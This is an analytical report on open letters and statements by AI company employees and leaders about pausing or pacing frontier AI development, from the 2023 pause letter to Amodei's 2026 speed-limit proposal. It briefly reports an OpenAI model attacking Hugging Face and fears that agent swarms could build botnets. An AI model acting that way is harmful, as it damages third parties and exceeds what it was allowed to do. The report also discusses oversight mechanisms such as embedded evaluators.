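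Almost none of the contributors had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Several thought a pause was the wrong step, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes described in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the organisers had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. One signer had not read the whole text. Alessandro Perilli, who runs a research and development firm, signed even though he did not want OpenAI or any other company "to stop doing what it's doing".

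They signed because they wanted to send a message, and different people had different audiences in mind:

- Some hoped to help the developers. Peter Reiner of the University of British Columbia thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious".
- Others wanted regulators to act. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would.
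- Many wanted public attention. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave as expected in new situations, said he would be happy with the side effects even if the moratorium failed.

Some signers did mean what they signed. Reiner thought it wise to step back and let everyone breathe. James Koppel, a software researcher, went further than the letter. He believed that nobody could safely develop anything more powerful than GPT-4, and that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to try. All of the signers believed that AI was moving too fast, or at least that speed without restraint was the wrong approach, though one wanted to stop indefinitely and another didn't want any company to stop.

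A signature on the pause letter is therefore decent evidence that a person was worried about the pace of AI, but poor evidence that they wanted a six-month halt. It is less clear how well this applies to insiders, because Struckman and Kupiec mostly name academics and identify no one as a current employee of a frontier AI company. The closest was Phillip Isola, an MIT professor who had spent a year as a visiting researcher at OpenAI. They also spoke to Yu-Ting Kuo, a retired Microsoft vice president, but he had not signed the letter.

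Insiders probably sign less casually than academics. A professor who endorses a letter while disagreeing with half of it risks some teasing from colleagues, but a DeepMind researcher who does so is publicly asking their own employer to stop its main project. Someone in that position needs a stronger reason to sign, so an insider's signature on the pause letter is probably stronger evidence of agreement than an academic's. An insider's absence is weaker evidence of disagreement, because some who agreed will have stayed away. The study can't test either idea, since it included no current insiders and nobody who declined to sign.

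### The statement on extinction risk

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, published the second letter, a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It was so short that people could hardly agree with only part of it. Fortune (2023) reported more than 300 signers at the launch, and the list on the center's *Statement on AI Risk* has since grown to about 690. This list is more reliable than the pause letter's because, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the organisers confirmed each signer by email or personal contact.

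Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed. So did many of their senior colleagues, including OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and five other Anthropic co-founders. Going by the affiliations on the list, about 30 signers were from OpenAI, about 15 from Anthropic and more than 60 from Google DeepMind. Krakovna, Kenton and Kumar, the DeepMind researchers who had signed the pause letter, signed this one too.

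Musk signed the request for a halt but not the warning, while his fellow chief executives did the reverse. Two of xAI's co-founders, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, did sign the warning. No leader of Meta's AI work signed it, and the only Meta employees who did were a research scientist and a director of marketing science.

Signing did not commit the three chief executives to any position on the pace of AI development. Like many of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey later that year, they could take the danger seriously without wanting slower progress. They might have thought, for instance, that a more careful company should keep its lead.

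The statement could still help a slowdown indirectly. Its organisers wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the worst risks seriously. If companies will slow down only when they trust their rivals to do the same, three rivals who say publicly that they believe in the danger have given one another some reason for that trust. But signing did not commit anyone to slow down, and the leaders of Meta, another large competitor, did not sign.

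Even the one-sentence extinction statement drew signers who had other main concerns. At least six of Struckman and Kupiec's contributors also signed it, including Vardi, who had told the students a month earlier that "Doomsday is not upon us" and that people should deal with present dangers. His signature is consistent with those remarks, because he had not said that doomsday would never come, but it doesn't show that he thought extinction was the most urgent problem.

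### The SB 1047 letter

On September 9, 2024, about 120 current and former employees of leading AI companies declared their support for California's Senate Bill 1047, which concerned severe harms from the most powerful models. State senator Scott Wiener had written the bill, and it was awaiting Governor Gavin Newsom's decision. According to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), the employees wrote that such models might soon give more people access to biological weapons or enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They considered it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for severe harms and put reasonable safeguards in place.

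None of this was a request to slow down. Supporters of the bill emphasized how little it would interfere with development. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it the "bare minimum" and stressed that it had no licensing regime and did not require companies to get a government agency's permission. OpenAI still opposed the bill, arguing that it would slow innovation. Anthropic asked for amendments and then judged the bill probably beneficial on balance.

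The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reported that the bill would also have protected employees' right to tell the attorney general or labor commissioner about a model capable of critical harm. That gave insiders a personal reason to support it. Three months earlier, 13 current and former workers had asked for similar protection in a letter, as the South China Morning Post reported in *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

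The most senior signers included Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Rob Keele, xAI's head of legal. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on aligning superhuman AI, signed after leaving the company. The letter is unusual because some signers publicly contradicted their own employers. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* gives an early total of 113 signers and cites the San Francisco Standard's finding that 37 of them, about a third, worked for companies that opposed the bill, including 19 at Google DeepMind. The others had either left the leading AI companies or worked for firms that did not oppose the bill, and they risked less by signing.

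Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, according to *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a statement by the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute asked for a halt again on October 22, 2025. Its new statement called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that people can develop it safely and controllably. The statement had almost 65,000 signatures when the institute described the launch in its newsletter, and the institute's website now shows 134,015.

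How much this would have required of companies at the time is debatable. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, described it as a call for a ban. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed it, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a proposal to require adequate safety measures (The Daily Beast, *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction*). Under the definitions used here, it is a pause because it calls for a halt until conditions are met, but it applies only to AI far beyond human ability. A company could have kept training better models for some time while maintaining that none of them was superintelligent.

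In another respect, the request was tougher than the one in 2023. The pause letter asked for at least six months, while this statement sets no time limit. AI researchers disagree widely about the risks, so a prohibition until they reach consensus could last for decades. An employee who wanted a short or moderate slowdown might well have refused to sign for that reason.

Few insiders signed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) lists 15 current staff members, about one in 4,300 of the signers at that time: six at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI. None of them were in the corporate leadership. It reports no signers at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. The institute's newsletter also mentioned researchers from Meta, who may have been former employees.

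Peng Zhang, the chief executive of the Chinese developer z.AI, was the only head of an AI company to sign. American opponents of a slowdown often argue that Chinese companies would never agree to one. A single signature is weak evidence against that argument, and it does not show whether Zhang would have accepted an enforceable rule.

### How well the pattern holds

Google DeepMind allows the closest comparison, since the employer stays the same. More than 60 of its staff signed the extinction statement, 19 signed the SB 1047 letter and 5 signed the Statement on Superintelligence. Fewer people signed as the requests became more demanding, even though the company was probably larger in 2025 than in 2023. The staff who signed the SB 1047 letter were willing to oppose their employer in public, so fear of annoying the company can't be the whole reason why so few signed in 2025.

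Other differences between the letters could also have caused that drop. Hassabis had signed the extinction statement himself, which made it safe for his staff to sign. The SB 1047 organisers specifically sought company employees, while the Future of Life Institute sought signatures from the general public, including celebrities and politicians. The lists don't show whether an employee who didn't sign had read the text and refused or had never heard from the organisers.

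The leaders' behaviour is similarly hard to interpret. The Future of Life Institute organised both requests for a halt, while another organisation issued the only statement that all three chief executives signed, so they may have objected to the organiser. In 2023 the institute was accepting money and advice from Musk, who had fallen out with OpenAI, and in its pause letter it criticised leaving decisions to "unelected tech leaders". A chief executive could support a coordinated slowdown and still not want to sign that letter.

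The response to SB 1047 suggests that their reluctance went beyond one organisation's wording. OpenAI opposed the bill, which did not require a pause, 15 months after Altman had called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. At least in that case, the leaders of a frontier company acknowledged the danger but would not accept a fairly modest legal duty to reduce it. Anthropic, however, mildly supported the bill.

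The company heads who asked for a halt (Mostaque, Leahy and Musk in 2023, and Zhang in 2025) all ran companies that were behind the leaders or had yet to start training frontier models. Halting frontier development would hurt such companies less than the leaders, and may even help them. But people who strongly favour stopping are less likely to build the most advanced AI company, so the same pattern could appear even if every signer was sincere.

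By July 2026, some leaders had become willing to sign a text about the speed of AI development. Nolan reported that more than 1,200 employees, including senior executives, had asked the US government to help build the tools for pacing it. They were asking for the means to slow down later, a smaller request than either of the halts their companies' leaders had declined to endorse.

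## The July 2026 employee statement, Pacing the Frontier

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a seven-sentence statement that ends with a request to the US government. Far more insiders signed it than had signed any earlier letter. The signatories asked for the ability to slow AI development later, but some news outlets reported that they had asked for a slowdown.

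### What the signers asked for

The signers write that AI could make the future dramatically better, but that this outcome is "not guaranteed". They add that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". A person who doubted that automation was close could still sign, because the signers attribute the belief to the companies. They admit that it is hard to predict how much automation would speed up progress, but they see "a real risk" that AI capabilities will outpace people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems.

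Some signers of *Pacing the Frontier* added personal comments about AI's role in its own development. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that the company's models do more of the work every month, including designing and analysing experiments, and that he doesn't know where the acceleration will end. An anonymous Anthropic employee wrote that colleagues debate whether AI will be improving itself beyond human control in two years or in four.

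The signers then write that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new dangers, improve security and supervise AI more closely. People can decline to use an option, and "may" leaves open whether they will need it. Someone who sees a one-in-ten chance that AI will have to slow down can agree with this sentence, because an option can be worth having even if it probably won't be needed.

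The signers say nobody has slowed down to gain that time because every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. This is the premise of the two-company game described earlier, and critics attacked it from opposite sides. In The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky objected that the companies "could just stop", while the economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. Sinofsky is right that Amodei could halt training at Anthropic, but Amodei can't halt it at OpenAI, and most of the signers don't run a company. Catalini's question is a good reason to make the effort international, as the signers propose, but it doesn't settle whether China would join.

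In *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who argues that frontier research has become so dangerous that it is no longer rational for anyone to do it, even if rivals carry on. Irving adds that if one lab stops, others will find it easier to follow. He grants that his conclusion depends on how dangerous the situation is. Mowshowitz did not agree that the industry had reached that point, but he was much less confident of this than he had been two weeks earlier.

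The signers end by asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They don't name any tools, set a deadline or say what should trigger a slowdown. They also don't ask their own employers to do anything. However, John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, commented that he would like the labs to start designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved.

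*Pacing the Frontier* does not make clear exactly what the tools would pace. In their comments on it, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI was unsure whether automated AI research is the right target, or the only one, and Lauren Deason of Meta wanted much more clarity about that phrase. Inspectors would need to see how companies use their models internally if it refers to AI systems doing AI research, but a limit on the computing power used in training might be enough if it refers to frontier models in general.

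The signers say the effort builds on existing work to monitor model releases, but a company can automate its research with models it never releases. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced capabilities into private systems, where few people could examine them.

Several outlets turned the request into a call for slower development. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire story, opened by saying that staff had urged the government to slow AI down so that safety measures could catch up. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* had a similar headline, but its first paragraph described the request correctly. The Next Web said explicitly that the request was not a call to stop.

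The mistake changes who counts as a supporter of slowing down. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed even though he doesn't think the present pace is dangerous yet. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called deliberate pacing "heavy-handed" and thought the world might never need it. Anyone who relied on ABC7's headline would think both wanted slower AI development now.

### Who signed and who did not

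The total rose from 1,134 to 1,171 and then to 1,224 by the day after publication, when Mowshowitz wrote about the statement. Willison reported 1,324 on August 2 in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Two days later, Josh Gottheimer, a congressman from New Jersey, put the total at "more than 1,300" in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

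About 86% of the people who had signed by August 2 were on the list at launch. Despite heavy news coverage, only 190 more signed over the next five days. This suggests that not knowing about the statement wasn't the main reason other employees hadn't signed. But they didn't necessarily disagree with it, since they may have thought one more name would add little to a list of more than a thousand.

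The launch list in *Pacing the Frontier* breaks down as follows.

| Employer | Signatures at launch | Senior signers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | Dario Amodei, chief executive; co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann |
| OpenAI | 330 | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer; Saachi Jain, head of safety |
| Google | 191 | Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind; Anca Dragan, vice president for AI safety and alignment |
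| Meta | 62 | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; Dawn Song, vice president of AI research; Summer Yue, director of alignment and risk |

Only 18 signatures came from anywhere else, including Thinking Machines, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral, so few, if any, can have come from Chinese developers. Ilya Sutskever, the former OpenAI chief scientist now at Safe Superintelligence, had signed by August 2.

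Amodei is the only chief executive among the twenty signers the organisers display first. The twenty do not include the chief executives of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) or Meta (Mark Zuckerberg). Mowshowitz also noted that xAI, now part of SpaceX, was "conspicuously missing".

OpenAI nevertheless backed the statement. It said that AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said that it supported the statement and pointed out that its chief executive had signed. ABC7 reported that Meta declined to comment to CNN and that Google did not immediately respond.

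On July 29, Altman told reporters at the US Capitol that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) later attributed this help to OpenAI's researchers. If managers approved the wording, the text is partly a company position rather than only the work of employees acting on their own. Neither article explains what OpenAI changed.

The companies' support makes signing less risky than it was in 2024, when 37 people signed the SB 1047 letter against their employers' position. Anthropic employees who signed in July 2026 were agreeing with their company's leadership, while Meta employees had less support from theirs. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", The Next Web reported. The 62 signatories from Meta may therefore have stronger convictions, on average, than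 the 533 from Anthropic.

### What share of staff signed

On the evening of July 28, the AI researcher Andrew Trask divided the number of signers at each of three companies by the number of staff that company had on LinkedIn. The first four columns below show his figures, which Mowshowitz reproduced. The last two columns estimate how many employees support the statement, under two assumptions about how many supporters signed.

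| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Signing rate | Support if one supporter in two signed | Support if one supporter in five signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 20% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 7% | 17% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 4% | 10% |

If only supporters signed the statement, the share of staff who support it is at least as large as the share who signed, and could be much larger. At Anthropic, where 9.8% of staff signed, support would be about 20% if half of supporters signed, and about 49% if a fifth of them did. Nobody knows what share of supporters signed, and it can't be worked out from the list of names.

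We also can't tell from these figures which company's staff are most supportive. Suppose that one in two supporters at Anthropic signed, one in six at OpenAI and one in ten at Google. Support would be about 20% at all three companies, even though Anthropic's signing rate is five times Google's. If instead only one in eight supporters at OpenAI signed, support there would be 27%, higher than at Anthropic.

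Several things could explain differences of this size in signing rates. Anthropic's staff could see that their chief executive and several founders had signed, while Google's staff had no public endorsement from their employer. The organisers may also have known more people at Anthropic. Or Anthropic may employ more people who worry about the speed of AI, since it has made safety part of its appeal to recruits. The signing rates are consistent with all of these explanations.

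Trask's staff numbers are also weak. LinkedIn counts can include former employees who haven't updated their profiles, and they miss employees who don't use the site. His figure for Google, 10,219, appears to cover only Google DeepMind, since Google as a whole employs well over 100,000 people. But the 199 Google signers list their employer simply as Google, and they include Toby Scales, a security executive at Google Cloud. Some of them therefore fall outside the staff count, and if that count is right, DeepMind's own signing rate must be lower than 1.9%.

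Trask's count of signers is a smaller problem. He searched the statement's web page for each company's name, which could count a person twice if they also left a comment. Using the 533 Anthropic signers on the launch list instead of his 546 would lower the company's rate only from 9.8% to 9.6%.

The share of all employees who signed is a poor guide to the views of the people who build the models, because LinkedIn's totals also include recruiters, lawyers and sales staff. These staff belong in a company-wide rate, and some of them signed, including a recruiter and a public-sector account executive at Anthropic.

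The share of OpenAI's researchers who signed is probably well above the 3.3% rate for all staff, because most OpenAI signers who gave a job title had technical jobs. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation, quoted by Mowshowitz, put the number of researchers at more than 1,000. As a hypothetical example, if OpenAI had 1,500 researchers and 250 of the company's 350 signers were researchers, 17% of them would have signed. Mowshowitz also thought that much more than 4% of the industry's best-known people had signed (4% was Trask's combined rate for the three companies).

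Treating the signing rate as a minimum level of support assumes that everyone who signed agreed with the statement. Some employees might have signed to please a manager, especially at Anthropic, but that can't explain the 267 signatures from people who withheld their names from the public list, since their managers would not see them there. Even so, the minimum applies only to support for this statement, so we have to look at the signers' comments to learn what they think about slowing down.

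### What signers want

Seventy of the 1,134 launch signers added a public comment. The comments show how widely the signers disagree, but they are not a representative sample, because people with strong feelings are more likely to comment.

Some employees want a coordinated slowdown soon. In *Pacing the Frontier*, Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" toward a point where AI's ability to build better AI runs away like a nuclear chain reaction. To survive, he wrote, "we must coordinate to slow down the race." David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, feared every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, thought there was nothing to lose from slowing down collectively, but like the other two, he did not offer to slow down alone.

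Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether or when AI development would need to slow, but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan for slowing it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whom Mowshowitz quotes alongside Ball, argued that having the option was "obviously good" because coordination would be hard and need preparation. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, believed that an attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good, but he signed because he would prefer a carefully planned attempt to one that governments improvised in a crisis.

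A few signers said what they would oppose. Vie McCoy of OpenAI was "not in favor of stopping" and promised followers who wanted faster progress that she would fight to keep a pause from lasting forever. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines objected that many proposals for a pause would give too few people control of AI. He signed partly because he thought mechanisms invented in a crisis would be bad.

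The signers also differ about the pace they would be slowing from. According to Mowshowitz, Ball wrote that he and most of the signers he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". This makes sense only if they expect automated research to speed up progress far beyond today's pace.

The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, also quoted there, expects that fully automated research would produce an advance as large as the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 at least once a day, compared with once every three to six months before. If an agreement limited companies to one such advance a month, progress would be about thirty times slower than Hammond expects without a limit, but three to six times faster than before. Ball could call that a slowdown, while a member of the public would experience it as a dramatic acceleration. A researcher who told AI Impacts in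 2023 that they wanted "somewhat faster" progress could also support the limit without contradicting themselves.

Grace Atwood of Anthropic took slowing down to mean directing more of the industry's effort to safety research, not reducing the pace of research and development. Under the definitions used here, that is a slowdown only if it makes capabilities improve more slowly.

Peter Wildeford reported that the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause". His summary is second-hand, but it covers people who might not have commented in public. It is also consistent with the public record, since none of the 70 comments asks companies to stop training models now. The signers have not ruled out a pause, though. Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for misaligned AI at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on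 AI development".

Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, also hoped the statement would show people in the United States, China and the various labs that everyone else believed "we need to slow this down". He thought this would make coordination possible. Such confidence can be enough for coordination when each side wants to match the other. But the signers agreed only that the world may need the option to slow down, and hardly any of them can have worked for Chinese companies, so each side learned much less about the other than Klingner had hoped.

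### The dispute over the wording

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went through the text clause by clause and concluded that the signers had understated the danger. He was glad that the statement existed and praised its clear warning about automated research, but he called it "decent by the standards of 2024" and thought it was far from candid. Mowshowitz published Soares's objections with a reply to each.

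His strongest complaint is about the opening. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, and that it is misleading to describe this by saying that a better future is "not guaranteed". He argued that if engineers disagreed this much about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz agreed that the "not guaranteed" sentence was the weakest and was sad that it wasn't stronger.

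Some signers agree with Soares about the danger. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Drake Thomas of Anthropic estimated a roughly 40% chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse, and a further 30% chance of a future with some good things that falls radically short of what a wiser civilisation could achieve. Thomas still endorsed the text, which he thought was probably close to the best that so many people could agree on. He would have preferred it to present the goal as avoiding catastrophe instead of realising AI's potential.

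Soares also objected to the suggestion that security measures and oversight would help, because he thinks human security would be useless against a machine rapidly improving itself. Mowshowitz replied that the signers present these measures as necessary but not sufficient. That is a fair reading, but the signers mention no other remedies, so a policymaker could easily conclude that these would be enough.

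In place of that sentence, Soares proposed writing that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". He argued that the signers could be blunt about the rest because the word "may" already kept them from committing themselves. Mowshowitz preferred this version on its merits but thought that many fewer people would have signed a statement with the word "stop" in it. Soares considered the word "pace" evasive, while Mowshowitz thought it was well chosen because it separates the request from earlier demands for a pause or a shutdown.

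The comments suggest Mowshowitz is right about the signatures. McCoy and Moore would probably have refused to sign a text about stopping, and Song might have too. Only 15 current insiders had signed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, although that statement also had a different organiser and came before an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face. A blunter text would have gathered fewer signatures, but outsiders would have learned more from each one about what the signer believed.

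Others wanted more detail instead of stronger language. The policy researcher Tim Fist pointed out that "Pacing the Frontier" does not specify what form an intervention should take, or offer evidence about the risks and the speed of progress that would convince lawmakers. Mowshowitz thought including either would have been a serious mistake. A specific proposal would have given people who agreed that tools were needed a reason not to sign, just as the word "stop" would have. But the lack of evidence is a weakness in a document meant for Washington. The anonymous Anthropic employee who described the debate over two years or four wrote that many politicians still suspect the companies' claims about AI are marketing, and a list of employees' names does little to prove them wrong.

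## What company leaders have said about slowing down

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI publicly backed either slower AI development or Dario Amodei's plan, which proposed a slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta refused to join them. The table shows which of the four requests described earlier is closest to what each leader said.

| Leader | Closest request | Date (2026) | Conditions or reservations |
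|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Slow down now | September and November | Wants limits that bind rivals too, and rejects a pause |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Slow down now | September and November | Expects progress to stay rapid, and wants shared limits |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Slow down now | September | Endorsed Amodei's essay without giving terms |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Slow down if others do | By June, and September | Thinks the details of Amodei's plan need work |
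| Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, Anthropic | Slow down if others do | June | Rivals must slow verifiably |
| Chris Lehane, OpenAI | Build the means to slow later | September | Wants compatible international rules |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Build the means to slow later | September | Doesn't want a handful of companies in control |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | None clearly | September | Shares the aim of building advanced AI safely |
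| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | None | September | Each company should set its own safe pace |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | None | September | Thinks market forces are enough |

None of the leaders in the table wants to stop AI development now. Altman's position is the hardest to classify because he wants progress to be slower than it "otherwise could be", which may mean slower than today or only slower than it would be if AI research were automated.

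### Positions before June 2026

Before 2026, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had signed the statement on extinction risk but had not signed any call for a halt. Musk had signed a call for a halt but not the statement.

In January 2026, Amodei published a 19,000-word essay about powerful AI, which he thought could be two years away. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast coming changes*, he wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz took this as a commitment to racing, because Amodei had written that others would go ahead regardless. The expectation that others would continue is a good reason not to stop alone but a weaker reason not to seek an agreement, since an agreement is meant to change what the others do.

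Hassabis may have gone further than Amodei, who rejects a halt. *What's Happening Now*, a commentary on Anthropic's June proposal, reports that Hassabis had already expressed openness to a pause if it applied to everyone, a condition no company can meet by itself. This account is second-hand, so it deserves less weight than the leaders' own words.

### Anthropic's June call for a way to pause

Favaro and Clark based their June publication, *When AI builds itself*, on evidence that AI was taking over more of the work of AI research. For example, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

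Anthropic also tested research judgement, where people still had the advantage. It found 129 moments when a researcher had led a session off course, and asked several models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the model's idea 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% for the best of April 2026. Because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, this is evidence that the models were improving, but not that they had better judgement than researchers.

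Favaro and Clark thought progress could stall, which would give governments the most time to adapt, but considered this unlikely. They worried more about scenarios with faster progress, including one in which AI does most of the development work while people choose the direction.

Anthropic wanted developers to have a way to pause before they needed one. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* described the trigger as AI improving itself faster than society could manage the consequences. CFR's *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* reported that several well-resourced companies in more than one country would have to agree, and that they would need a credible way to show they had slowed. Scientific American noted that Anthropic loosely modeled the idea on the agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Those agreements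 were between two governments, whereas this one would also have to bind competing companies.

Anthropic did not promise to stop alone, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* made clear. Favaro and Clark thought that an effective slowdown "would likely be a good thing", but that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. This worry is different from the fear of losing money to a rival. It also applies to a partial agreement. If four careful companies slow down and a careless fifth doesn't, the fifth may end up in front.

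IGP's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) challenged the premise for a pause. IGP had already published research disputing that self-improving software would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. If that research is right, the conditions for a pause may never arise, though the option to pause could still be worth preparing.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

Three months later, Amodei asked companies to slow down, not just prepare. After the attack on Hugging Face, he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

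Amodei still thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023. He has always judged a slowdown by what developers would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, and he compared studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models can do these things, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes that if companies gained even a year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and used that time to advance alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

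This is a good argument about alignment research, which needs models that can misbehave, but a less convincing reason to have dismissed the 2023 pause altogether. The organisers of the pause letter also wanted time for companies to agree on safer procedures and for governments to start work on rules, neither of which required more capable models. Amodei now says that pacing would give the public more time to deliberate about AI, which was also true in 2023.

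If AI is advancing quickly, gaining a year or two would require a large slowdown. For example, if models would reach a critical level in twelve months at the present rate, companies would have to slow to half that rate to gain one year and to a third of it to gain two.

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company lets embedded evaluators check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess the alignment of its models and training processes. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*, reported that they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
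2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Some of this is legally difficult without government support, since competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that companies must slow down, but his September plan left most of the slowing to a coordinated agreement. Anthropic promised to take only the first step on its own, and having evaluators present does not in itself slow a company down. Evaluators mainly let rivals trust one another's promises in the second step. Critics such as Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

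### A speed limit without a pause

In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei is more specific about the law he wants. He recommends that it cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier more generally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that US states should be free to go further in most areas and that companies that obey the new law should remain liable for harm.

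Under the speed limit, a company that develops a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified government agency could extend the wait. Meanwhile, the company could keep using its older models for research, so the rule would slow self-improvement without stopping it.

If each generation of models takes 90 days to build, and the company needs the latest generation to build the next, a 60-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 150 days. The company would then build between two and three generations a year instead of about four. In practice the effect would be smaller, because researchers could make some progress with the older models.

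Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, used the group's forecasting model to estimate the effect of the wait. If it began in January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the wait applies to every small improvement, which is stricter than Amodei's proposal. A wait of this length would therefore provide only a small part of the year or two Amodei hoped for in September, unless the agency extended it or the other measures added much more time.

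Lifland wants a longer wait and favours capping the computing power that companies use for AI research. Amodei prefers to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. He would let the government stop a model's training or release if the model posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland supports that power but expects disputes over its use, because nobody can yet reliably assess a model's risks.

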